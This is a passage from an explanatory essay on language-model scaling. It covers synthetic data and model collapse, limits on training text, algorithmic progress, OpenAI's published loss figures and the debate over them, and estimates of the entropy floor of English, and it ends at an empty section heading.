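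Developers can also train on synthetic data, which is text written by models. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI alone was generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But it is unclear whether a model can learn anything new from such text.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) warned in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that if each model trains on the output of the one before, later models get worse. They call this model collapse. As *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises their account, rare things disappear first, and eventually the output becomes narrow and repetitive.

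Suppose one story in 1,000 features a badger, and a model writes 1,000 stories to train its successor. Even if the model gets the odds exactly right, there is a 37% chance that none of them features one. The successor then never learns about badgers, so it can't pass them on. Over many generations, rare subjects keep disappearing this way, and only outside data can bring them back.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that this assumes people throw away the old data. They trained successive generations of small models on simple children's stories. When each new set of synthetic stories replaced the previous training data, the loss rose with each generation. When they kept the original stories and added the new ones, the loss stayed level or fell.

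They also proved a version of this for a simple statistical model. If each generation's data replace the previous data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, generation *i* adds at most 1/i² as much error as the first. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the total error never exceeds 1.65 times that of the first generation, however many generations there are.

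The two sides partly disagree about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider it avoided if the error stays below some limit, but the scaling hypothesis requires the error to keep falling as data grow. *Context Collapse* describes a proof, for simplified models, that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop further improvement. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse, and that each generation of models may also need fresh human data.

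*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports results from more than 1,000 models trained on mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Rephrased pages on their own were no better than ordinary ones. Textbooks written by a model were clearly worse on their own, and mixtures containing them showed some of the patterns that theories of model collapse predict. Larger models tolerated synthetic text less well, and the experiments covered only one generation of it.

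Synthetic data works best when something can check it. A program can verify a calculation, run a piece of code or score a game, so developers can discard the failures and train on what remains. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing games against itself, and the rules of each game determined the winner. Essays and historical claims are much harder to check.

Even unchecked generated text can help a model use its original data better. Kim and colleagues trained a new model on real text plus the output of an earlier model of the same size, and the new model outperformed the earlier one. It learned more from the facts in the real text without gaining any from outside it.

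### What would a shortage leave unlearned?

Running out of text looks almost harmless when measured by average loss. In the Chinchilla refit, limited data adds 0.075 nats to the loss with 1.4 trillion tokens, 0.031 with 15 trillion and only 0.009 with 400 trillion. The data formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to the usual training methods implies roughly 0.06 nats with 400 trillion, though they used different text. Both estimates for 400 trillion tokens are long extrapolations.

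A model with a low average loss can still lack a lot of knowledge. The example used for the theory of quanta assumed that a model must see 100 relevant tokens to learn each piece of knowledge. If one token per trillion is relevant, a training set of 15 trillion contains only 15 of them, and the model needs nearly seven times as much text. If one per 100 trillion is relevant, the whole indexed web contains about five, and the model could learn that piece only by inferring it from other things it knows.

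More compute can help when data is scarce. Extra epochs, stronger weight decay or synthetic exercises might let a model learn more from five descriptions of a rare disease, and perhaps work out which drugs would be dangerous for a patient who has it. But no amount of compute will recover a measurement that nobody wrote down, unless something else in the text determines it. Kang and colleagues saw a simple form of this problem. Words that were common in the test text but rare or absent in training raised the loss, and none of their training sets covered all of these words.

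The kind of text matters too. A model trained on another trillion tokens of shortest taxi routes would learn little about how to recover from a wrong turn. Villalobos and colleagues expect that models will eventually have to learn from users, sensors and their own experiments to gain information about the world that people haven't written down.

### Do better methods count as scaling?

The 13-fold growth in effective compute includes a factor of 2.5 for better methods, and it's debatable whether that factor should count as evidence for scaling. It is also very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists estimates for pretraining with ranges that stretch from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Epoch's best guess is about 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, but this includes post-training and is based on capability instead of loss. The guess in *What's going on with AI progress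 and trends?* (2025) is that progress on loss alone had recently been somewhat below threefold a year.

Much of the gain in training efficiency may come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public training sets and model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and newer model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. The gain from data may be smaller for large models, which have more capacity to spare for low-quality text.

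Other methods help more as compute grows. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves 10% at a small scale but is four times as efficient at a large one. This happened with Transformers, which in experiments described by Epoch AI were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs, an older kind of network, at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. This is an exception to Ord's claim that better algorithms leave the exponent unchanged. The gain exceeds 20,000-fold if the trend is extended to 10²³ operations and combined with smaller improvements and Chinchilla's better balance of parameters and data. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so most of that figure is extrapolation.

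These gains needed both a new idea and more compute, so they don't clearly favour either Branwen's strong hypothesis or his weak one. The strong version assumes a suitable architecture, so the discovery of the Transformer isn't evidence for it, but the Transformer's continued improvement with scale can be.

If developers had kept their methods fixed and only increased compute 5.2-fold a year, reducible loss would have fallen by 22% a year instead of 32%, so by this estimate scale alone would account for most of the improvement. But the old methods might not work at today's scale. Patel and Han point out that much research on model design has gone into preventing very large training runs from becoming unstable, running out of memory or becoming very slow. Without that work, developers couldn't have used much of the extra compute.

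## What do the loss records of leading models show?

The experiments behind the scaling laws mostly used small models, and for years the companies with the largest models kept those models' losses secret. Outsiders had to use finished products to judge whether pretraining was still working, and those products combine a base model with everything added afterwards. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures for the base models alone.

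### The dispute over a wall

In his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that scaling laws were only observations, which might stop holding just as Moore's law might, and that getting better at predicting words was not the same as getting better at understanding. A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which was much more capable than its predecessors. Marcus kept his view and predicted that in 2024 several companies would match GPT-4 but not far surpass it.

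By November 2024, journalists were hearing similar accounts from inside the companies. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described disappointments at Google and Anthropic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on social media that "there is no wall".

Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that May to start his own company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December, he said that pretraining as we know it would end, because compute keeps growing but data does not, since there is only one internet. A year later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the field had gone from an age of research (2012 to 2020) to an age of scaling (2020 to 2025) and was returning to research with much bigger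 computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

Sutskever's statement was taken seriously because he had committed so much to next-token prediction. His claims were about the supply of text and the usefulness of further scaling, and neither implies that larger models would stop getting better at prediction.

Orion came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o. Many users liked its writing, but smaller reasoning models beat it at maths, and OpenAI withdrew it from its developer platform that July. Many people saw it as a sign that scaling had hit a wall. According to a summary of their discussion by the software company Weights & Biases, OpenAI's own researchers judged it by its loss on the company's internal code instead of by public benchmarks, because models often see benchmark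 questions during training.

### OpenAI's figures

Pachocki published that measure on 22 November 2026 for 13 models, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI had tracked loss privately since at least 2019 and had tested on internal code since GPT-3.5. The last column below converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct next token.

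| Model | Loss (log-perplexity) | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model at the stage when OpenAI's models began solving open maths problems | About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

The improvement from 40% to 48% took more than three years and applies to every token, so its effect multiplies over long texts. The internal model gives a 1,000-token stretch of code about 10⁷⁷ times the probability that GPT-4 does, and could compress the same code into about 20% less space.

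A model with a perplexity near 2 can still be almost certain of much of a program, such as a closing bracket or the second half of a variable name. If it predicted four tokens in five perfectly and gave the fifth a probability of 3%, its average loss would be about 0.7, which is a perplexity of about 2. So most of the remaining loss may come from a minority of hard tokens, where the programmer made a choice that the earlier code doesn't reveal or that takes some thought to work out.

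The improvement was very uneven. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had much the same loss as GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5, released between them, had a lower loss, which GPT-5.5 roughly matched only in 2026. Loss began falling again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2's loss was far lower than GPT-5.2's.

This gives both sides of the old dispute some support. The doubters were right that OpenAI's mainstream models were hardly improving through pretraining, but they took this for a limit of the method, and the later models show that it wasn't one, at least not at that level. GPT-4.5 had already shown this on OpenAI's own measure, although its reviews suggested the opposite. Raschka says that pretraining never plateaued and merely became boring because attention went to reasoning models, but "never" is too strong for OpenAI's mainstream models. Their curve hardly moved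 for almost three years, which is a plateau whatever the cause.

### Seven times faster

In METR's analysis, Cotra and Denain fit two straight lines to the losses plotted against release dates, leaving out the unreleased internal model. Loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than a year at the later one.

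As the previous section explained, steady growth in effective compute should make the curve flatten, so an acceleration needs an explanation. The size of the acceleration is uncertain, though, because it is a ratio whose denominator, the earlier slope, is very small. If that slope had been 0.030 instead of 0.022, the ratio would be about 5, and if it had been 0.015, the ratio would be about 10. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports that METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The points are also few and not all independent. For example, GPT-4o and o1 each have a loss of about 0.904, as one would expect if they share a base model.

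Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests that part of the difference comes from the years before, when OpenAI's loss was rather flat and Anthropic's kept falling. OpenAI therefore had more catching up to do, which would make its recovery look more dramatic.

### Why did the curve bend?

gw (2026) gives the most ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on METR's analysis. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and released a model code-named Spud around March 2026, almost exactly where METR's line bends. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also accumulated far more computing power than its previous base models used, so it could apply that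 research and then train larger models in quick succession. gw estimates five to six months between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2, enough for a training run of the usual three to four months.

gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, only that it is the hypothesis to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out. I.e. before concluding that something new has sped up research, one should subtract the effect of a company catching up with itself.

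In every fitted scaling law, loss falls as effective compute rises. So if the loss of a company's mainstream models barely changes for almost three years, either the laws have failed or very little extra effective compute went into those models. The second is easy to believe, because a company that serves hundreds of millions of users has good reason to keep its base models small. When OpenAI did train a much larger one, GPT-4.5, its loss was clearly lower, but it was too expensive to keep in service.

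Another possible explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. OpenAI's agents were doing a growing share of its research in 2026, so they may well have contributed. But a catch-up would also produce a sharp bend, and the two explanations differ mainly in what should happen next. A catch-up ends when the stored-up research and spare computing power run out, so the curve should flatten again. If AI is accelerating research, loss could keep falling this fast or faster. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI helping to discover them.

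### The indices that didn't bend

Neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a matching acceleration in 2026. Three METR researchers suggest, in a note described by Techkoll, that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing more before they answer, which the base model's loss doesn't measure. Models can use many output tokens on both indices, and OpenAI's models have relied on this skill and on better base models to varying degrees over time.

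METR hypothesizes that from late 2024 OpenAI's models gained mainly from learning to reason at length, and that in 2026 they gained more from better base models. If so, the indices could rise steadily as one source of progress took over from the other. The hypothesis comes from a note that had less review than METR's usual reports.

The history of the indices fits it fairly well. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that was still growing in late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) splits the trend in Epoch AI's index by company. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up similarly only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same reasoning breakthrough arriving later. OpenAI's scores sped up while its models' loss was nearly flat, and the loss began falling faster more than a year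 later.

This makes it hard to measure progress with either curve alone. The 2026 drop may also reflect a real gain in accuracy on OpenAI's code that has so far been worth less than earlier gains of the same size.

### Could the measurement be misleading?

Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, because OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small.

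A small test set makes the measured loss noisy, but probably not noisy enough to explain the 0.178-nat gap between GPT-4 and the internal model. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2 nats, the average over only 10,000 independent tokens would be uncertain by about 0.02 nats. The true uncertainty is larger because tokens in the same file aren't independent, but some of the noise cancels out in comparisons because every model is tested on the same text. The remaining noise could still easily exceed smaller differences, such as the one between GPT-4's 0.91 and GPT-4o's 0.904.

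The more serious worry is whether the text is representative. Ord also objected that recent models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code may fall faster than their understanding of other subjects improves. In the study of open-weight models described earlier, Ivanov found that the choice between code and web pages made little difference to the link between loss and ability across models from many developers. This only partly answers the objection, because OpenAI in particular may have moved towards code in 2026, just as coding agents became one of its main products. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the same 13 losses on novels, court judgments and chemistry papers.

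A model's age could distort the record in a similar way. If the test code calls a software library released in 2023, a model whose training data end in 2021 will predict the library's function names badly because its data contain no examples of the library. A newer model's data may contain thousands. Its loss would be lower because it was trained on more recent facts, which is a real gain in knowledge but has little to do with scale.

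If OpenAI didn't correct for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then GPT-4o and its successors are better than their losses suggest, and progress in the slow years was faster than it appears. Suppose the newer tokenizer cuts the same code into 3% fewer tokens. A model that predicts the code exactly as well as before would then have a loss of 0.938 per token instead of 0.91. By a rough calculation, adjusting for this would reduce METR's ratio from seven to about five.

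No such correction could explain the drop in 2026. For an unchanged model's loss to fall from 0.90 to 0.732, OpenAI would have had to switch to a tokenizer that splits the same code into 23% more tokens. Developers have mostly moved towards longer tokens because they make models cheaper to run.

So the overall fall is unlikely to be an illusion, whereas the exact slopes deserve little trust.

### More compute or better methods?

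Raschka would "still love to see the same plot with training FLOPs on the x-axis". Without the training compute for each model, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from better methods.

OpenAI did publish one chart of that kind, in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The company fitted a power law with a constant term to the losses of small models on its internal codebase. The curve correctly predicted GPT-4's loss, even though the small models were trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The prediction worked because OpenAI used the same methods at every size. The 13 models in the new record span more than three years of changes in data, architecture and training, so their losses don't follow a single curve.

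We can calculate how much effective compute the record implies if we guess the entropy floor of OpenAI's code. The table uses the exponent of 0.178 from the Chinchilla refit, which is risky because the refit used a different kind of text.

| Assumed floor (nats) | GPT-4's reducible loss | Internal model's reducible loss | Implied increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.532 | 5 times |
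| 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.332 | 11 times |
| 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.132 | 120 times |
| 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.052 | 4,200 times |

The answers differ by a factor of almost a thousand, so we can infer little about compute from the losses alone. OpenAI presumably thinks the floor is no higher than 0.68, because it expects to reach that loss. The previous section's growth rate of 13 times a year would have produced an increase of more than 10,000 times since GPT-4's release. Even the increase in the last row is smaller than that. This fits gw's account that the company put its resources elsewhere for much of the period, but the estimates are too crude to prove it.

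Separating the effects of compute from those of methods is even harder. Brockman's remark about two years of research suggests that methods mattered, while the stock of unused computing power suggests that scale did. GPT-4.5 is the best evidence for scale in the record, since OpenAI's main change was to make the model larger.

Better data may also be part of the answer. Patel and Han's small models gained far more from newer datasets than from newer designs. They found that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, and adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in test scores. They also point out that an automated researcher could find better data by trial and error, training on one mixture after another and keeping whatever helps. If OpenAI's gains came from better data, the curve could keep falling quickly for a while without any new idea about architecture.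 But Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, tens of millions of times fewer than a frontier run, so the result may not hold at that scale.

OpenAI could separate these effects by training one model with its 2023 methods and data at 2026 scale and another with its 2026 methods and data at 2023 scale, then comparing both with its existing models. The first would be very expensive to train, and the run might fail partway through. The second would be cheap, but the comparison would understate the benefit of any method that helps more with more compute. Davidson argues that this effect makes estimates of algorithmic progress depend heavily on how one measures it.

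### What would come at 0.70?

OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when its loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. At METR's faster rate, a model at 0.732 would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the slower rate, it would reach 0.70 in about a year and a half and 0.68 in a little over two years. Nothing special should happen at 0.693, the point in this range where perplexity is 2.

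The case for expecting new abilities as loss falls is that OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of around 0.76, which no earlier model had done on anything like that scale. But Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss applies fully here. People first saw that the models could do mathematics and then looked up the loss.

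It isn't clear that the lower loss of 0.76 made those problems solvable. The models that solved them had also gone through much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4 and could reason for far longer. GPT-4's base model, with a loss of 0.91, might solve some of the problems if it had the post-training and thinking time of a 2026 model. If it solved none, that would be good evidence for a threshold. We can't tell from the published record which would happen, because base models and post-training improved over the same months.

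Pachocki published the figures to argue for shared limits on loss. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would each agree not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit of 0.70 makes sense only if what a company can build at that loss is dangerous and can be roughly predicted. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan worries companies held back in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Ivanov estimates that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if his results for open-weight models carry over to closed ones.

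Ivanov also gives a contrived example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It has an infinite loss on any text that contains a Z, but it could still be extremely capable at everything else.

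## Could prediction become nearly perfect?

Nearly perfect prediction could mean two things. A model's loss might come close to the entropy floor, so that its probabilities are almost exactly right even when nobody could know what comes next. Or the floor itself might be close to zero, so that a good enough model would almost always predict the next token correctly. A model that gives heads and tails 50% each predicts a fair coin perfectly in the first sense, but it still gets about half the tosses wrong.

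### The cost of nearing the floor

Chinchilla's formula gives a rough estimate of how much compute it would take to approach the first kind of perfection. With the rounded exponents that DeepMind first published, the formula gives a reducible loss of about 0.25 nats per token for a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Cutting that to 0.01 would take over a billion times as much compute.

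The 2024 refit is more reliable and gives a lower compute estimate. It puts the same model at 0.157 nats, and reaching 0.01 takes about 5 million times Chinchilla's compute. That is around 3 × 10³⁰ operations, or some 6,000 times the compute behind Grok 4. The best use of that compute would be to train a model with roughly 200 trillion parameters on 2,400 trillion tokens of text. Villalobos and colleagues put the effective stock of public text at about 400 trillion tokens, so developers would run out of text long before reaching that total.

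Even a gap of 0.01 nats per token is easy to detect in a long passage. Over 1,000 tokens it adds up to 10 nats, so a perfect predictor would typically give the passage about 22,000 times the probability that the model does.

Most algorithmic improvements get more out of each operation without changing the exponent. Effective compute would still have to increase 5-million-fold, but if it kept growing 13-fold a year, that would take only about six years from Chinchilla's level. A method that raised the exponent from 0.178 to 0.3 would reduce the required increase to about 10,000-fold. Either way, the new methods would also have to learn from less text.

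### Are the exponents too small?

In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) argue that accurate prediction would take far too many resources. They compare language models with scientific simulations. The Monte Carlo method, which averages many random samples, has a scaling exponent of 1/2, so cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times the work, and scientists already consider that slow. The same cut takes 10¹⁰ times the resources with an exponent of 0.1, and 10²⁰ times with Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 for compute.

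These figures treat the whole loss as error, as Ord's measure of accuracy did, so they too overstate the resources needed. Coveney and Succi acknowledge that a loss of zero may not be the right target, but they think this would stop mattering if models had to do quantitative science.

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, take up the objection directly. They accept that the loss has a floor, which they call a pedestal, and that the part above it falls with an exponent of about 1/3. Suppose the floor is a share p of the loss at the smallest scale. The floor then dominates once the scale N is well above

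((1 − p)/p)³

which is only 729 if p is 10%, and about a million if p is 1%. Modern training sets are far larger, so the total loss falls very slowly, and Succi and colleagues conclude that scaling is unsustainable with or without a floor.

The formula is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because total loss also falls slowly when a model has little left to learn. Under the refit, cutting the reducible loss tenfold takes about 400,000 times the compute. That is far less than 10¹⁰ times, but still very poor by the standards of scientific computing, so Coveney and Succi are partly right.

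Succi and colleagues also use Sharma and Kaplan's formula, 4/d, to argue that any data with more than 40 dimensions must have an exponent below 0.1. But 4/d is the lowest the exponent should be, so the actual exponent could be higher. They make a more interesting point about rough data, which breaks the formula's assumption that the right prediction changes smoothly between similar contexts. In a turbulent fluid, the velocity difference between two points shrinks only as the cube root of the distance between them. They reckon such roughness would cut the exponent to a third of its value, but they don't measure how rough language is.

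### Shannon's guessing game

Whether the floor could be near zero depends on the entropy of text. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the classic attempt to estimate it in 1951, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*. He asked a person to guess a text one character at a time, choosing from 26 letters and a space. The person kept guessing until they found the right one, and Shannon recorded how many guesses it took.

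The list of guess counts contains all the information in the text. An identical twin, who would make exactly the same guesses, could use it to reconstruct every letter. Since most of the counts are 1, the list is also much easier to compress than the text. If qᵢ is the share of letters that took i guesses, the entropy in bits per letter lies between

Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i  and  −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

Shannon used passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. With 100 letters of context, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100, which gave bounds on the entropy of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The lower bound would be exact if every letter were a choice among equally likely options, as Mahoney explains in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*. The upper bound would be exact if every position were equally uncertain. Neither condition holds, since the first letter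 of a word is much harder to guess than the last. The entropy should therefore lie between the bounds.

Shannon warned of considerable sampling error. He had also proved the lower bound only for an ideal guesser, though he thought other errors more than offset this.

In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King had subjects bet on the next character instead of guessing it. The subjects divided their money among the 27 symbols, and a bet on the right one paid 27 times the stake. Someone who always puts half of their money on the right character multiplies it by 13.5 each time and has a loss of 1 bit, so a gambler's loss can be calculated from how fast their money grows. Teahan and Cleary (1996) report in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* that the method gave an upper bound of 1.25 bits per character on the same biography. At that loss, a gambler's money grows about elevenfold per character.

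Language models have now replaced these upper bounds with tighter ones. A model's average loss can't be lower than the entropy, apart from chance variation, so it serves as an upper bound. In Greene's test on news articles from 2026, the best model needed 0.60 bits per byte, at the bottom of Shannon's range. This doesn't show that Shannon was wrong, since the articles were different text and a model can use far more than 100 letters of context.

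More context makes text easier to predict, even over long distances. Shannon thought the entropy of English levelled off at around 100 characters of context, according to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, 2025). Scheibner used language models to measure it over longer distances and found that in many texts it was still falling at 10,000 characters. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) proposes that this happens because a reader is never quite sure which rules a particular text follows and keeps learning them while reading.

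### A billion bytes of Wikipedia

A compression contest provides a stricter upper bound, because any knowledge stored in the program adds to the measured size. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* compresses the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia and ranks programs by the combined size of the compressed text and the decompressor.

| Program | Total size (MB) | Bits per byte |
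|---|---|---|
| gzip | 322.6 | 2.58 |
| nncp, leader in March 2026 | 107.3 | 0.86 |
| tufazip, September 2026 | 105.4 | 0.84 |

*tufazip* (He, 2026) describes the last entry, which was in second place when it was submitted, so the record is lower still. The entry uses a Transformer with 163 million parameters that starts from a pretrained model of only 4.33 MB and keeps learning as it compresses the file, much as in the prequential coding described earlier.

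The 0.84 is higher than Greene's 0.60 partly because the contest counts nearly everything a program has to learn toward its score, whereas Greene didn't count the size of the models. The Wikipedia file also contains a lot of markup, so neither figure is a clean estimate for English prose.

### Hilberg's conjecture

Could the floor fall all the way to zero if the context were long enough? In 1990, Wolfgang Hilberg replotted Shannon's results on logarithmic axes and proposed that the total entropy of a text grows only as the square root of its length:

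H(n) ∝ √n

where n is the number of characters. The uncertainty about the next character then shrinks as 1/√n. If it were 1 bit after 100 characters, it would be 0.1 after 10,000 and 0.01 after a million. As *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) points out, this means that a long enough past would completely determine what comes next.

Most researchers doubt this and prefer a relaxed version:

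H(n) ≈ hn + c·n^β

Here h is the entropy rate, the uncertainty that remains no matter how much of the text a reader has seen. The second term covers what the reader can eventually learn, and it grows more slowly than the text because β is below 1. Hilberg's original conjecture is the special case where h is zero and β is 1/2.

*Multiperiodic Processes* (Dębowski, 2023) gives reasons to distrust claims that h is zero. Hilberg had data for at most 100 letters of context. Kaplan's scaling laws also have no floor, but fitting a power law plus a constant can be numerically unstable, so the data may not show whether a floor exists. A third argument for h being zero, based on how the longest repeated passage grows with the length of a text, turned out to be about a different measure of entropy.

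Dębowski also describes two artificial languages that make the disagreement easier to understand. In the first, an author keeps picking facts at random from an endless numbered list and says whether each is true. Someone who has read about fact 17 will always know the answer when it comes up again, but they can never predict which fact the author will pick next, so h stays above zero. In the second, every item returns according to its own clock, and only the clocks' starting positions are random. Once readers have worked those out, only items they haven't seen before can surprise them, and h is zero.

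Real writing looks more like the first language. A model could encode every fact about Jefferson and still fail to predict which one a biographer will mention next. Even one reported coin toss per million characters would keep h slightly above zero. So h is very unlikely to be exactly zero, but it could be well below what today's models achieve.

### Why the fitted floor is a weak estimate

The constants in scaling laws are extrapolations, although they look like a more direct measurement. They can change a lot with the fitting method or the formula, as the two Chinchilla fits and the results for computer code showed. The refit's constant of 1.82 nats per token is about 0.6 bits per byte, assuming that a token holds 4 to 4.57 bytes.

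The constant may also include error caused by the network's design. *On AI Scaling* gives the example of a dataset whose entropy is 2 bits per token. If the best possible settings of a particular kind of network reach only 2.1, the fitted floor will be 2.1 however large the networks get, though a different design might do better. The constant also applies only to one mix of text and one range of context lengths.

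### People are worse at this than small models

Branwen thought that models would need human-like understanding to predict text as well as people do. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had 60 people read passages from web pages and guess the next token, showing them the right answer after each guess. The participants made 18,530 guesses and got 29% of them right. GPT-3 got 56%, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice didn't seem to help much, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses still scored between 26% and 32%.

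Part of the gap came from the tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words, people came considerably closer to the models.

Accuracy ignores how confident a guess is, so the researchers also tried to measure human perplexity. Nobody can give probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so participants saw two candidates, one real and one from a small GPT-2 model, and said how likely each was to be real. The researchers used many of these comparisons to estimate the probability a person would give to the true token. People again did worse than the small GPT-2. This result is rougher than the accuracy result because it rests on only 120 passages, some participants found the scoring confusing, and people are bad at giving calibrated probabilities.

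GPT-2 was clearly worse than people at writing coherent text, so predicting well and writing well must be quite different skills. A writer needs only one good continuation, but a predictor has to estimate how likely all the plausible ones are. This includes details that readers barely notice, such as how often people choose "big" over "large". Models have also learned more names and facts than any one person knows. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model could predict the next token better than people and still be poor at planning.

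This makes "human level" a bad target for the loss. A person and a model with the same loss would make different mistakes. The model might lose track of who is speaking, while the person might not know how common a surname is. Branwen may still be right that the remaining improvements require understanding, but we shouldn't expect any particular ability to appear when a model's loss falls below a person's.

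### What scale can't remove

Some text is unpredictable because the events behind it are random. No one can predict the result of a fair lottery draw better than chance, so even a perfect predictor has a loss of 3.3 bits on each decimal digit.

Other text depends on facts that appear in neither the context nor the training data. For example, the owner of a private phone number knows its digits, but a model that has never seen the number can only guess them.

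Chaotic systems are harder to classify, because they follow definite rules but magnify tiny differences. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. To forecast 20 days further ahead with the same accuracy, meteorologists would need measurements about 1,000 times as precise. Even a model with perfect knowledge of physics would be almost as uncertain as everyone else about the weather on a distant date, because nobody has measured the air precisely enough.

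Finally, a text may contain everything needed to predict what follows, but working it out may take too much computation. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse a good one. Suppose a web page prints 30 random letters and their 256-bit hash. The letters contain only 141 bits of information, so the hash almost certainly identifies them uniquely. If the letters come first, a model that can run the function predicts the hash perfectly. If the hash comes first, finding the letters would take tens of trillions of years, even at 10²¹ guesses a second.

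| Order on the page | Total loss with unlimited computation | Total loss for a model that can run the function only forwards |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, then hash | 141 bits | 141 bits |
| Hash, then letters | 141 bits | 397 bits |

Suppose a text contains a 256-bit hash followed by the 30 random letters that produced it. With unlimited computation, a predictor could list every hash that 30 letters can produce, which would reduce its loss on the hash to 141 bits, and then identify the letters with no further loss. An ordinary model, to which the hash looks random, loses 256 bits on the hash and another 141 on the letters. The extra 256 bits are reducible by definition, but no feasible amount of scale would remove them unless someone finds a weakness in the hash function. The practical floor on loss may therefore be somewhat above the entropy. The difference is probably small for most prose,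 which rarely contains hashes, but software projects contain many.

### More context lowers the floor

Missing facts are the easiest of these problems to fix, because a developer can put them in the context. In the tea and coffee example, where "tea" comes next three times in four, the floor is 0.562 nats. Suppose that in half of these stories an earlier page says that the woman drinks only tea, and that in the other half tea and coffee are equally likely. A predictor with the earlier pages in its context has no loss in the first half and 0.693 nats in the second. The added context lowers the average loss to 0.347 nats, although the story and the predictor's skill are the same.

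The same thing happens gradually in real text. If Cagnetta and colleagues' power law for Wikipedia articles kept holding, a context ten times as long would remove about 46% of the gap between the current entropy and its limit.

Context can also include more than the earlier part of a document. A programmer's next line may depend on a bug report that the file never mentions. Putting the bug report before the file would probably help the same model predict the code better. Search results could also help it predict news reports, and recent satellite images could help with weather reports. So the lowest possible prediction error for English or code depends on the context the model is given.

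### Do small errors add up?

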